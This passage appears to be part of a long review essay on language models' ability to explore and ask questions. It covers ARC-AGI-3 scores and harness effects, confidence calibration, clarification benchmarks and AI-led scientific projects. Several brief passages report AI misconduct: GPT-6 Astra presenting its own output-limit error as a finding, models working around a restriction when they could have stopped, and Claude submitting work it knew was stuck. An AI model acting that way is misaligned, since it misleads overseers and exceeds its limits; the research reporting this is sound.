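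The models reliably understood machines that any one blicket could activate but struggled with those that needed a combination, even when the evidence was just as good. Human adults have a similar bias. A procedure that had the model propose possible rules and then eliminated some of them reduced the bias considerably without retraining.

### Games without instructions

These tests are small, and the model knows its goal. But the games in ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, come with no instructions, rules or stated goals, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

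*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use some or all of five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. The designers left out numbers, letters and recognizable pictures. They checked that a player making random moves for a million steps could not finish any level after the first, so a model is very unlikely to get far by luck.

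In one public game, LS20, the player walks around a maze, and a figure in the corner of the screen works as a key. The player can enter the goal only when the key matches it in shape, colour and orientation. Some floor tiles rotate the key, and others change its colour or shape. The player has to discover all of this, including that there is a key. The only confirmation of success is that the level changes.

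*Schema* (2026) reports that 25 of the 135 games are public, 55 are "semi-private" (used in tests that the organizers run themselves), and 55 are for a competition. The semi-private games are a better test than the public ones because developers cannot tune a system on them in advance.

The score depends on the number of actions. Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, summarize the rule, which for a completed level is

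level score = min[(h / a)², 1.15]

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline. An uncompleted level scores zero. The game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. In a game with six levels, a model that completes the first three at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. A model that completes all six but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%.

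Exploration therefore has a drawback, as it does with the slot machine. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the squared penalty strongly favours analysis and planning over trial and error. But the size of the penalty depends on when the model explores. Suppose the baseline on every level is 40 actions. Twenty extra test moves on level 1 lower the game's score by less than 3 percentage points, and the same 20 moves on level 6 lower it by about 16. Testing early is worthwhile if it saves moves later. A model can't work this out from the scoring rule, because nobody tells it the rule.

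The baseline comes from people who were also seeing the games for the first time, so it includes some exploration. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a controlled study of 458 participants. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, so a typical person does not score 100%. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48%, presumably because many people failed some levels or were slow on others.

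### From below 1% to 100%

When the ARC-AGI-3 games came out, the best models scored below 1%, while people could solve every game. The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on the semi-private games of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In the spring of 2026, these results looked like strong evidence that language models can't learn by acting.

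ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July. Opus 5 also finished five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", a harness that uses the developer's own way of preserving the model's reasoning between moves. One run with the adapter, at the highest reasoning setting, scored 98.6%. In that run, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

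ARC Prize found that once leading models understand how a game works, they usually play about as efficiently as people. It had expected people to keep needing fewer actions, even after machines could finish the games.

Astra got more information out of each observation than most people did, but at a much higher price. The scoring rule doesn't penalize thinking between moves, so a model that takes few actions may still have considered many possible explanations before acting. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

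By November, three companies had models above 97%. The standard-harness scores in the table come from ARC Prize for GPT-6 Astra and from a news report on ARC Prize's December results for the other models (Faisal, 2026, in *ARC Prize 2026*).

| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
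| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The order of the models changes with the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 is clearly ahead in the first column and third in the second.

### Why the harness matters so much

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains most of this difference. The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored badly on simple puzzle games. OpenAI looked at the game records and found two causes in the official harness.

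After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, eventually including the model's early moves.

Losing earlier reasoning is particularly damaging to exploration, because a test is useful only if the model remembers what it was testing. Suppose a model thinks that any of four rules might explain why a block moved. It presses a key for which two rules predict one result and two predict another, so the outcome rules out two rules and gives the model 1 bit of information. On the next turn, the record contains the key press and the new picture, but not the list of rules. Unless the model saved that list in a note, it must work out the possible rules again from the pictures,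 and it may come up with a different list or repeat the test.

OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarizes a conversation when it grows too long. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch at every move. OpenAI has a commercial interest in recommending its own settings, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra found a larger effect.

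Those tests also suggest that something besides retained reasoning contributed to the gain. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. It scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. If the model wrote little or no private reasoning at that setting, there was little to preserve, and most of the gain must have come from something else, such as a better record of its earlier moves.

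ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a fair way to compare companies, and believes a future general intelligence should be able to succeed by choosing its own notes. That is reasonable to test, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players didn't lose their train of thought after every key press.

Other harnesses go beyond memory and prescribe a method of inquiry. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Schema. The model first decides which parts of the picture are objects, then writes the rules of the game as a program and checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far. It plans its moves inside the program and revises the program when the game does something unexpected. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), NVIDIA researchers combined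 memory with a similar working model of the game. Neither team changed the language model's weights.

All of these groups tried GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 public games:

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA's memory and model of the game | 85.1% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

The last score is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues replayed every game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. The public games were also available while people designed these harnesses. Even so, the same model's scores range from 13% to 95%, and anyone who judged its ability to experiment from the first row would have been badly wrong.

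### An open model that keeps files

The ARC Prize competition sets much tighter conditions. Entrants must run an openly available model on one graphics processor, without internet access, and finish all the games in nine hours. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights. The games used for the leaderboard are not public.

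Frieder's agent learns about each game by forming a hypothesis about the rules, testing it with a short batch of actions, and writing the result in a file. The files hold confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses, and reusable scripts. They remain available when the context fills up and the agent has to start a new one. The record of rejected hypotheses serves roughly the same purpose as GX-Chen and colleagues' procedure did for models with the blicket detector.

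The test games don't change the model's weights, and the system has no separate component trained to choose the most informative action. Sutton has complained that an unexpected event doesn't change a language model. Here the event changes the files instead, which is apparently enough for a game that lasts less than an hour.

The result is weaker evidence about whether reinforcement learning is necessary. One of Frieder's selected submissions switched after six hours to weights trained by reinforcement learning, and the published summary does not attribute the 75.56 to a particular submission. It credits many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component.

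Aioanei and colleagues entered the same competition with the same model but a different harness. Their best entry scored 34.38, less than half the other team's score. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness either, because the two teams also compressed the model differently, but it fits the pattern in the GPT-5.6 scores.

### Models that can solve the puzzle but not the game

Many models still do very badly. ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test from the same organization, is a useful comparison because the model has to infer a pattern from a few worked examples but doesn't have to collect the evidence itself.

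| Model | ARC-AGI-2, evidence supplied | ARC-AGI-3, evidence found by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury 3 Preview | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 score almost the same when they are given the evidence, but their scores differ by 70 points when they have to find it. This looks like the gap in *QuestBench*'s planning problems between solving a problem and identifying what information is missing from it.

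But the table can't prove that the smaller models are bad at exploring. ARC Prize does not state which harness produced each score, and a game lasts hundreds of moves, so a model with a poor memory would fail however good its experiments were. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, and much of that difference came from the harness. Running the smaller models in Frieder's harness would be a simple way to find out how much of the gap comes from the models themselves.

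### Do the models test their rules?

A high score shows that a model found rules good enough to win with, but not that it tested them. Aioanei and colleagues looked for such tests directly in recordings of games played by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and by people.

In LS20, a tile marked with a white plus turns the key. In one recording, the model stepped on the plus, saw a flash, and concluded that it had collected the plus. It then walked to the goal, which opened because the key now matched. The goal would have opened whether or not the plus had been collected, so opening it did not show whether the model's explanation was right. A few moves later, the model noticed the error and wrote that "the plus was NEVER collected".

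In nine of 18 human recordings, the player turned the key again before going to the goal, which undid the match but gave a second look at what the tile does. The model did this less often, in one of four comparable plays. The numbers are small, and some of the people may have stepped on the tile by accident.

The researchers also had other AI agents read 50 plays in which the model got stuck on a level. The model had stated a rule in every one. The readers judged that it had tested the rule before relying on it in 11 plays, partly tested it in 25, and not tested it in 14. These verdicts depend heavily on the reader, so they don't show a clear weakness. A second reader, which hadn't seen the first verdicts, found a test in 21 of the 32 plays it read, compared with eight of the same plays in the first reading.

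Failed plays can also make a model look less able than it is. Aioanei and colleagues restored four failed plays at a chosen point and let the model continue ten times from each, without help. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 attempts. A single retry with added advice would therefore have succeeded about half the time even if the advice was useless.

Training the model to check its rules more often made it complete fewer levels. The researchers collected 736 replies that the model had rewritten to include a check, and trained it on them. On 30 new games, the share of stated rules that the model checked against the record rose from 18% to 82%, but the number of levels it completed fell from 141 to 55.

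The model's replies had also become more than three times as long, while it still had 48 minutes for each game, so the checks may not have caused the whole decline. But every training example contained a check, so the data couldn't teach the model when to skip one. Training on good questions alone caused a similar problem in conversation. In the slot machine example, trying arm B once gained 0.1 coins on each later pull, but a player who kept testing B after ten empty pulls would lose money. Reinforcement learning on outcomes is better suited to teaching when to check, because it rewards a check only if the whole attempt goes better with it.

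### A world that always gives the same answer

ARC Prize does not claim that these scores show Astra is a general intelligence, and it names several limits of the games. Their format is narrow and fixed. Their rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Their goals are closed, meaning that a designer decided in advance what counts as winning. ARC Prize is already working on a successor, ARC-AGI-4.

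Deterministic rules take unusually few trials to learn. If stepping on the plus turns the key once, it will do so every time, so one trial is enough. By contrast, if a drug helps 60% of patients and a placebo helps 40%, one recovery raises the odds that the patient had the drug only from even to 3 to 2. An investigator needs many patients and some idea of when to stop, and must not give up on the drug after two early failures. The slot machine studies tested this kind of patience, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't, so a model could score 100% on it and still judge noisy evidence poorly.

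The games are also forgiving in other ways. Nothing changes while the player thinks, and the player can restart a failed level. Every game has a solution that an ordinary person can find in about 20 minutes. A biologist has none of these guarantees, and may spend a year on a question that turns out to have no answer of the expected kind.

Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two tests, intentionally or not. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code correctly in its reasoning, though the prompt never mentioned it. Practice on thousands of invented grid games would teach a model how such games tend to work, but it would still have to discover the rules of the hidden games by experiment. Its knowledge of how grid games work would be much less useful in a laboratory.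 No published evidence shows how much practice of this kind Astra or its rivals have had.

### Which version of the argument the games refute

Leading language models act in unfamiliar games, learn what their actions do, and use what they learned to win, while their weights stay fixed. The claim that a language model "cannot go out there to make new observations" is therefore now false in its everyday sense.

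The game results also refute premise 4, that people still do the inquiring when a model has tools. The best evidence comes from the runs with the provider adapter, which mainly preserves the model's own work. Nobody told Astra which key to press or what to look for. The runs with the Schema harness are weaker evidence because a critic could say that the harness supplies the scientific method and the model only fills in the details.

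The critics' strongest claim, that models trained only on text prediction and human feedback cannot learn to experiment, has not been refuted, but only because the leading models have had other training and so don't test it. The only relevant observation *ARC-AGI-3* reports is that base models which don't reason before answering still did poorly in March 2026 even on ARC-AGI-1, where the evidence is supplied. This slightly favours the critics, but poor pattern-finding is a different fault from an inability to experiment, and Chinchilla's odd-one-out games are still more relevant.

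The best models in these games don't usually go ahead when they should find out more, so the modest version of the claim is wrong about them. It may be right about many of the smaller models. But every game hides its rules, so the scores can't show that a model explores because it has noticed a gap in what it knows.

The games test motive further than a medical case or a round of Battleship does, because the model has to discover its goal. But someone still put the model in the game, and a designer chose the goal. Better evidence that a model has its own motive to investigate would be behaviour closer to that of the nine people in LS20 who turned the key again when they could already have walked to the goal. A model did the same in one of the four plays. A model that did this often would probably score worse, because every extra step counts as an action.

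## Noticing that information is missing

Unlike a game with hidden rules, an ordinary request may give no sign that anything is missing. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the customer list" may think the instruction is complete, but it could mean deleting duplicate entries or customers who left years ago. The agent has to notice the ambiguity by itself. It can then ask, look for the answer elsewhere, or pick a meaning and carry on.

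### When a question is worth the interruption

Let p be the probability that the agent's current reading of the request is right, L the loss if that reading is wrong, and c the cost of asking. Going ahead loses (1 − p) × L on average, so the agent should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose acting on a wrong reading wastes 100 minutes and asking a question takes 3. If the probability p that the agent's reading is right is 0.95, going ahead loses 5 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. At p = 0.98, going ahead loses 2 minutes on average, so the agent should proceed. The options break even at p = 0.97.

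How often an agent should ask depends on the job. If nobody can restore the deleted customers, L might equal 10,000 minutes, and the agent should ask even at p = 0.999. If the user is asleep and won't reply for eight hours, and the agent has nothing else to do, it should go ahead with the 100-minute job however unsure it is.

The rule assumes that the reply removes all doubt. If a vague reply would only raise p from 0.95 to 0.97, the question saves 2 minutes and isn't worth the 3 minutes it takes. The same calculation applies to looking up the answer. At p = 0.98 the agent shouldn't interrupt the user, but it should spend half a minute searching the company's files if the answer is there.

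The rule also needs an accurate p. If an agent reports 98% confidence but is right only 82% of the time, it expects to lose 2 minutes by going ahead but loses 18 on average, six times as long as asking takes. An agent that reports 90% confidence but is right 99% of the time makes the opposite mistake, asking a question that takes 3 minutes to avoid an average loss of 1. Researchers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar rule for an agent that keeps updating its estimate of success as it works and can hand the task to a stronger model. In its simulations, the method also failed when the estimates were badly calibrated.

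### How far to trust a model's confidence

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy on questions they answered as agents. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90% or more, its confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

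In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They used the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% scores 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than the guesser.

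A human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. But the Brier score also rewards knowing the answers, and the volunteer was right only 70.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each had stated their average accuracy as their confidence on every question, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. So the volunteer seems to have been better than Gemini at separating right answers from wrong ones, though this is only one person.

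An agent often has to estimate its chances of success before it starts, when it has less information. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports such estimates for tasks that models carry out by typing commands into a computer terminal, and every model was overconfident. On the easier of two sets of tasks, the gap between predicted and actual success was 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

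Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a larger gap in mathematics. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. Its average forecast was 61.7%, but it settled only 10.3% of them. The selection may explain part of the gap, because a model with erratic forecasts will mostly pick problems whose difficulty it has underestimated. The model still tended to give higher forecasts to the problems it settled, so the forecasts were more useful for ranking problems than as probabilities.

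These studies measure confidence in an answer or in finishing a task, whereas the p in the rule is about the request. An agent may be sure that it can buy a shirt without knowing which size the user wears. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents rate at each step both their confidence in their next action and how incomplete the request seemed. If the incompleteness rating passed a threshold, the harness sent a request for clarification instead of the action.

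Matsnev tested this on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked a necessary detail. Agents were graded by F1 score, which falls when an agent overlooks a missing detail or asks about a complete request. Across five models, splitting the estimate raised the average score on the household tasks by 73% compared with asking for a single confidence figure. The models' weights didn't change, so they apparently already contained information that the single figure left out.

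### Taking details out of software tasks

Researchers can measure whether an agent notices missing information by removing details from fully specified tasks. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a vaguer summary of each of 500 reports of real software faults. The agent received either the full report or the summary. A second model played the user and answered any questions the agent asked, using the full report.

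When the instructions didn't mention questions, the agents almost never asked any. The researchers then tried telling them that they could ask if anything was unclear (the neutral prompt) or that asking was critical to success (the strong prompt). The table shows how often each model asked.

| Model | Vague report, neutral prompt | Full report, neutral prompt | Vague report, strong prompt | Full report, strong prompt |
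|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The strong prompt had the desired effect only on Claude Sonnet 4, which asked more about vague reports but no more about full ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked more about both. DeepSeek-v2 asked less when told that asking was critical, and nobody has explained why.

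These rates may be too low for agents that investigate before asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that read files for five turns and then asked a good question would have counted as one that didn't ask. Yet they also found that the Claude Sonnet models asked efficiently because they explored the code first and then asked only about what they couldn't find there.

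In a separate experiment, the prompt required the models to ask questions. Every model then fixed significantly more of the vaguely described faults than it did without asking, with gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 reached 54%. The comparison slightly favors asking, because the simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which the full reports didn't necessarily include.

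### Gaps that appear during the work

Some gaps are obvious from the start, as in a summary with the details removed, but others appear only once the work is under way. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 programming and database tasks with about four gaps each. One database task requires the number of "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick", and the agent may not realise that this matters until it finds that the database has no such category. The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. The colleague supplies the missing detail if the question is about one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

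The results for the database tasks show how often each model succeeded at least once in three attempts, and how well it asked.

| Model | Success with all details supplied | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
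| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than 36.2% of the gaps, and success rates fell from 67–85% to under 10%. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the database requests but not explore the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%, so most of the gaps were not visible at the outset.

The models were better at asking than the fall in success suggests. An agent has to close every gap to succeed, and if it has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it finds all four only 14% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models almost always failed without help, so p was close to zero and guessing was nearly always wrong. The shares of gaps in the fourth column are therefore the better measure, but they are still low. Newer models have since replaced all four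 models tested.

Phone assistants have a similar weakness. *iPrefBench* (2026) distinguishes between details that an agent can work out from the user's history and details that only the user knows. By default, no agent asked for more than 44.3% of the details that only the user knew, and 60% to 77% of the agents' questions were necessary. With an explicit clarification stage, agents asked more questions and completed more tasks successfully, but a larger share of their questions was unnecessary.

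A fuller test would vary how much each missing detail matters. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to do this for long tasks. According to Scale Labs, the method rates each part of an instruction by how critical it is and how easily an agent could recover it, then deletes that part or makes it vaguer. Those ratings correspond roughly to L and p, so these tasks could show whether agents ask more when a mistake would be worse.

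### Disagreement as a warning

If a model's own confidence is unreliable, disagreement between models may be a better guide. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, had five models answer the same request and grouped the answers by meaning. They then calculated the entropy of the groups, the same measure of uncertainty as in the guessing games, and took a value of 0.45 or more as a sign that the request needed clarification. If four models agree and one differs, the entropy in natural logarithms is

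−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50

so this part of the method recommends asking unless all five models agree.

Comparing several models' answers doesn't reliably show whether a request is missing information. Five models that all take "football" to mean the same sport will agree about an ambiguous request, and five poems about autumn will differ even if the user left nothing out. Yang and colleagues therefore had another model judge whether the request was complete, and a further one decide when that judgment conflicted with the comparison. They used the results to train a single model with 8 billion weights, which doesn't need the others after training.

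On one set of requests, the trained model decided correctly whether to ask 81.9% of the time, compared with 55.7% for Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size without this training. On CLAMBER, a broader set, the figures were 65.2% and 53.1%, where chance is 50%. A simpler version of the training reached 74.6% accuracy on the first set using disagreement alone, 73.4% using the judgement of completeness alone, and 79.6% using both, so the two signals evidently detect different gaps. Yang and colleagues scored the decision to ask and the quality of the question, but not whether the final answers improved.

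### Questions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how often an agent asks questions in ordinary work, which tests with planted gaps can't show. It covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On more complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often and users interrupted it more often, but Claude's questions increased faster. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

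This pattern makes sense, since complex tasks leave more room for misunderstanding and usually take more work to redo. Anthropic points out that it doesn't show Claude asked at the right moments. Interruptions are also a low standard for comparison. Users with around ten sessions interrupted in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%, and they could only interrupt when they noticed a problem.

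When Claude stopped itself, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%. When users interrupted Claude, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Claude probably should have asked for some of that information, although users may also have remembered things that no question would have brought out. Claude itself classified the reasons, and the sessions date from late 2025 and early 2026.

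We learn less about whether models can ask questions from trials of whole jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard that the research organisation Epoch AI sets for its employees. A model can fall short of that standard for many reasons besides missing information, so the result isn't evidence for or against an ability to ask questions.

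An earlier round of the same trials does include a clear failure to check. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Rerunning a few cases with a higher limit would have exposed the mistake, without any information from a user. In October 2026 Anthropic also reported that its models had often worked around a restriction when they could have stopped.

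### Unable or unwilling

An agent that doesn't ask for missing information may not have noticed that it was missing, or may have noticed and gone ahead anyway. The software tests include examples of both. Llama 3.1 asked about vague and complete reports equally often. The strong prompt roughly doubled both rates but didn't help the model tell the reports apart, so the model was willing to ask but couldn't tell when information was missing.

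Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions when it had a choice, even when told in the prompt that asking was critical. When it had to ask, it asked roughly six questions per fault and got more information than any other model. It could clearly choose useful questions, but it is unknown whether it could also notice when one was needed, because every report in the experiment where it had to ask was vague.

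Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed a problem but didn't act on it. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort the failed attempts by type. In 45% of the failures that it classed as alignment problems, Claude recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The two GPT models more often acted on a wrong belief without expressing doubt, which looks more like a failure to notice.

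Training encourages models to go ahead without asking. Raters who judge a single response can't see what a question would have led to, and most programming tests supply complete instructions and reward only working code. In reinforcement learning on such tasks, there may be nobody to answer, so a question just uses up a turn. Training may also make a model's estimate of p less accurate. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite earlier findings that human feedback distorts models' internal probabilities, and that further training in reasoning can make models less likely to abstain when a question has no answer.

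Sometimes a model doesn't ask because it was instructed not to. A company that runs agents overnight may tell them never to stop for questions, and an agent's compliance isn't evidence that it can't notice missing information. To separate ability from preference, an experimenter could first ask the model only whether each request is complete, then give it the same requests as tasks, with the option of asking questions. If it identified 90% of the gaps in the first part but asked about only 20% of them in the second, the problem would be mostly one of preference. Matsnev's method makes use of this difference, because the model only has to report that a request seems incomplete and the harness turns the report into a question.

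Trinh and colleagues changed the preference by training Qwen3-32B with a reward of 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. On new tasks, the model asked about more of the gaps, a larger share of its questions were relevant, and it succeeded more often. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it had learned more than a list of typical omissions.

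Under this reward, a question with probability q of hitting a gap earns points on average when 0.3q > 0.1(1 − q), or when q is above 25%. With four gaps, the final reward lowers this threshold to about 15%. In the example with 100 minutes at stake and a 3-minute question, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 3%, and it shouldn't ask at all if the user won't reply until morning. A model trained with the same points on every task gets no practice at telling these situations apart. Rewards based on the actual time lost to each mistake and each question could give it that practice.

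## Setting one's own questions

Nobody told the models what to try next in the hidden-rule games, so Premise 4, that people do the inquiring when a model has tools, is wrong about those games. But the narrower claim that people decide what is worth finding out still stands. For example, an agent that asks which customers to delete is still working on the user's question.

Suppose a city asks an agent why its number 12 bus runs late, and the agent checks whether the delay begins at a particular stop. The city didn't ask about stops, but this is a sub-question whose answer helps explain the delay. If the city instead asks for next year's research ideas, the agent might propose studying whether passengers who miss a connection give up on buses altogether. That is a new research question, though the agent proposed it on request. Suppose, finally, that while working on the delay, the agent notices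 that ticket sales at one stop double every third Thursday, which has nothing to do with the number 12. If it spends an hour finding out why, it is pursuing a question that serves no assigned purpose.

Leading models can clearly derive sub-questions, since they need many of them to win an unfamiliar game. Scientific work is a better place to look for models posing other kinds of questions, because the people involved usually say who posed each one.

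### Who did what in three scientific projects

The table shows how people and models divided the work in three projects from 2026.

| Project | Who posed the question | Who chose or supplied the evidence | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts | OpenAI, with about 4,000 problems | The model chose its lines of argument | Mathematicians and proof-checking software |
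| Anthropic's enzyme search | Anthropic's scientists, in one prompt | Agents chose which DNA to examine, and scientists ran the laboratory tests | Agents filed 19 reports, and scientists reviewed them |
| Anthropic's protein designs | Anthropic, with 15 targets | Claude produced the designs, and outside laboratories tested them | The laboratories, by measuring whether the designs bound |

Mathematics is the simplest case. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. They averaged about three hours of ChatGPT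 Pro computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

So nobody steered most of these attempts after they had started. The model was given the 4,000 problems, but it had to come up with the sub-questions that any long proof depends on, such as whether a simpler statement would be enough and whether that statement is true.

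OpenAI's list also makes it possible to count failures, at least roughly. There was one group of results for about every 11 problems. That kind of count was missing from an earlier batch, ten problems that OpenAI described as having seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success. An agent that chose its own questions would make this worse, because it could pick questions it already expected to answer. (When ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open problems that it expected to settle, it settled only about a tenth of them, but it was choosing from problems that people had already posed.)

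People did more of the work on that earlier batch than the word "autonomous" might suggest. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that people used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote each argument in a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. Lean can establish that a proof is correct, but not that anyone needed the theorem.

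### The repeats beside the enzyme

Claude had more freedom in Anthropic's search, which Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They chose reverse transcriptases as a test case. These enzymes copy RNA into DNA, and biologists use them as laboratory tools. Claude's only brief was to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters.

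*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which one agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they worked. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, they collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to review.

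One of those reports came from a detour. While reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, an agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature, and filed its report. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the repeats in bacterial DNA that led to modern gene editing. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

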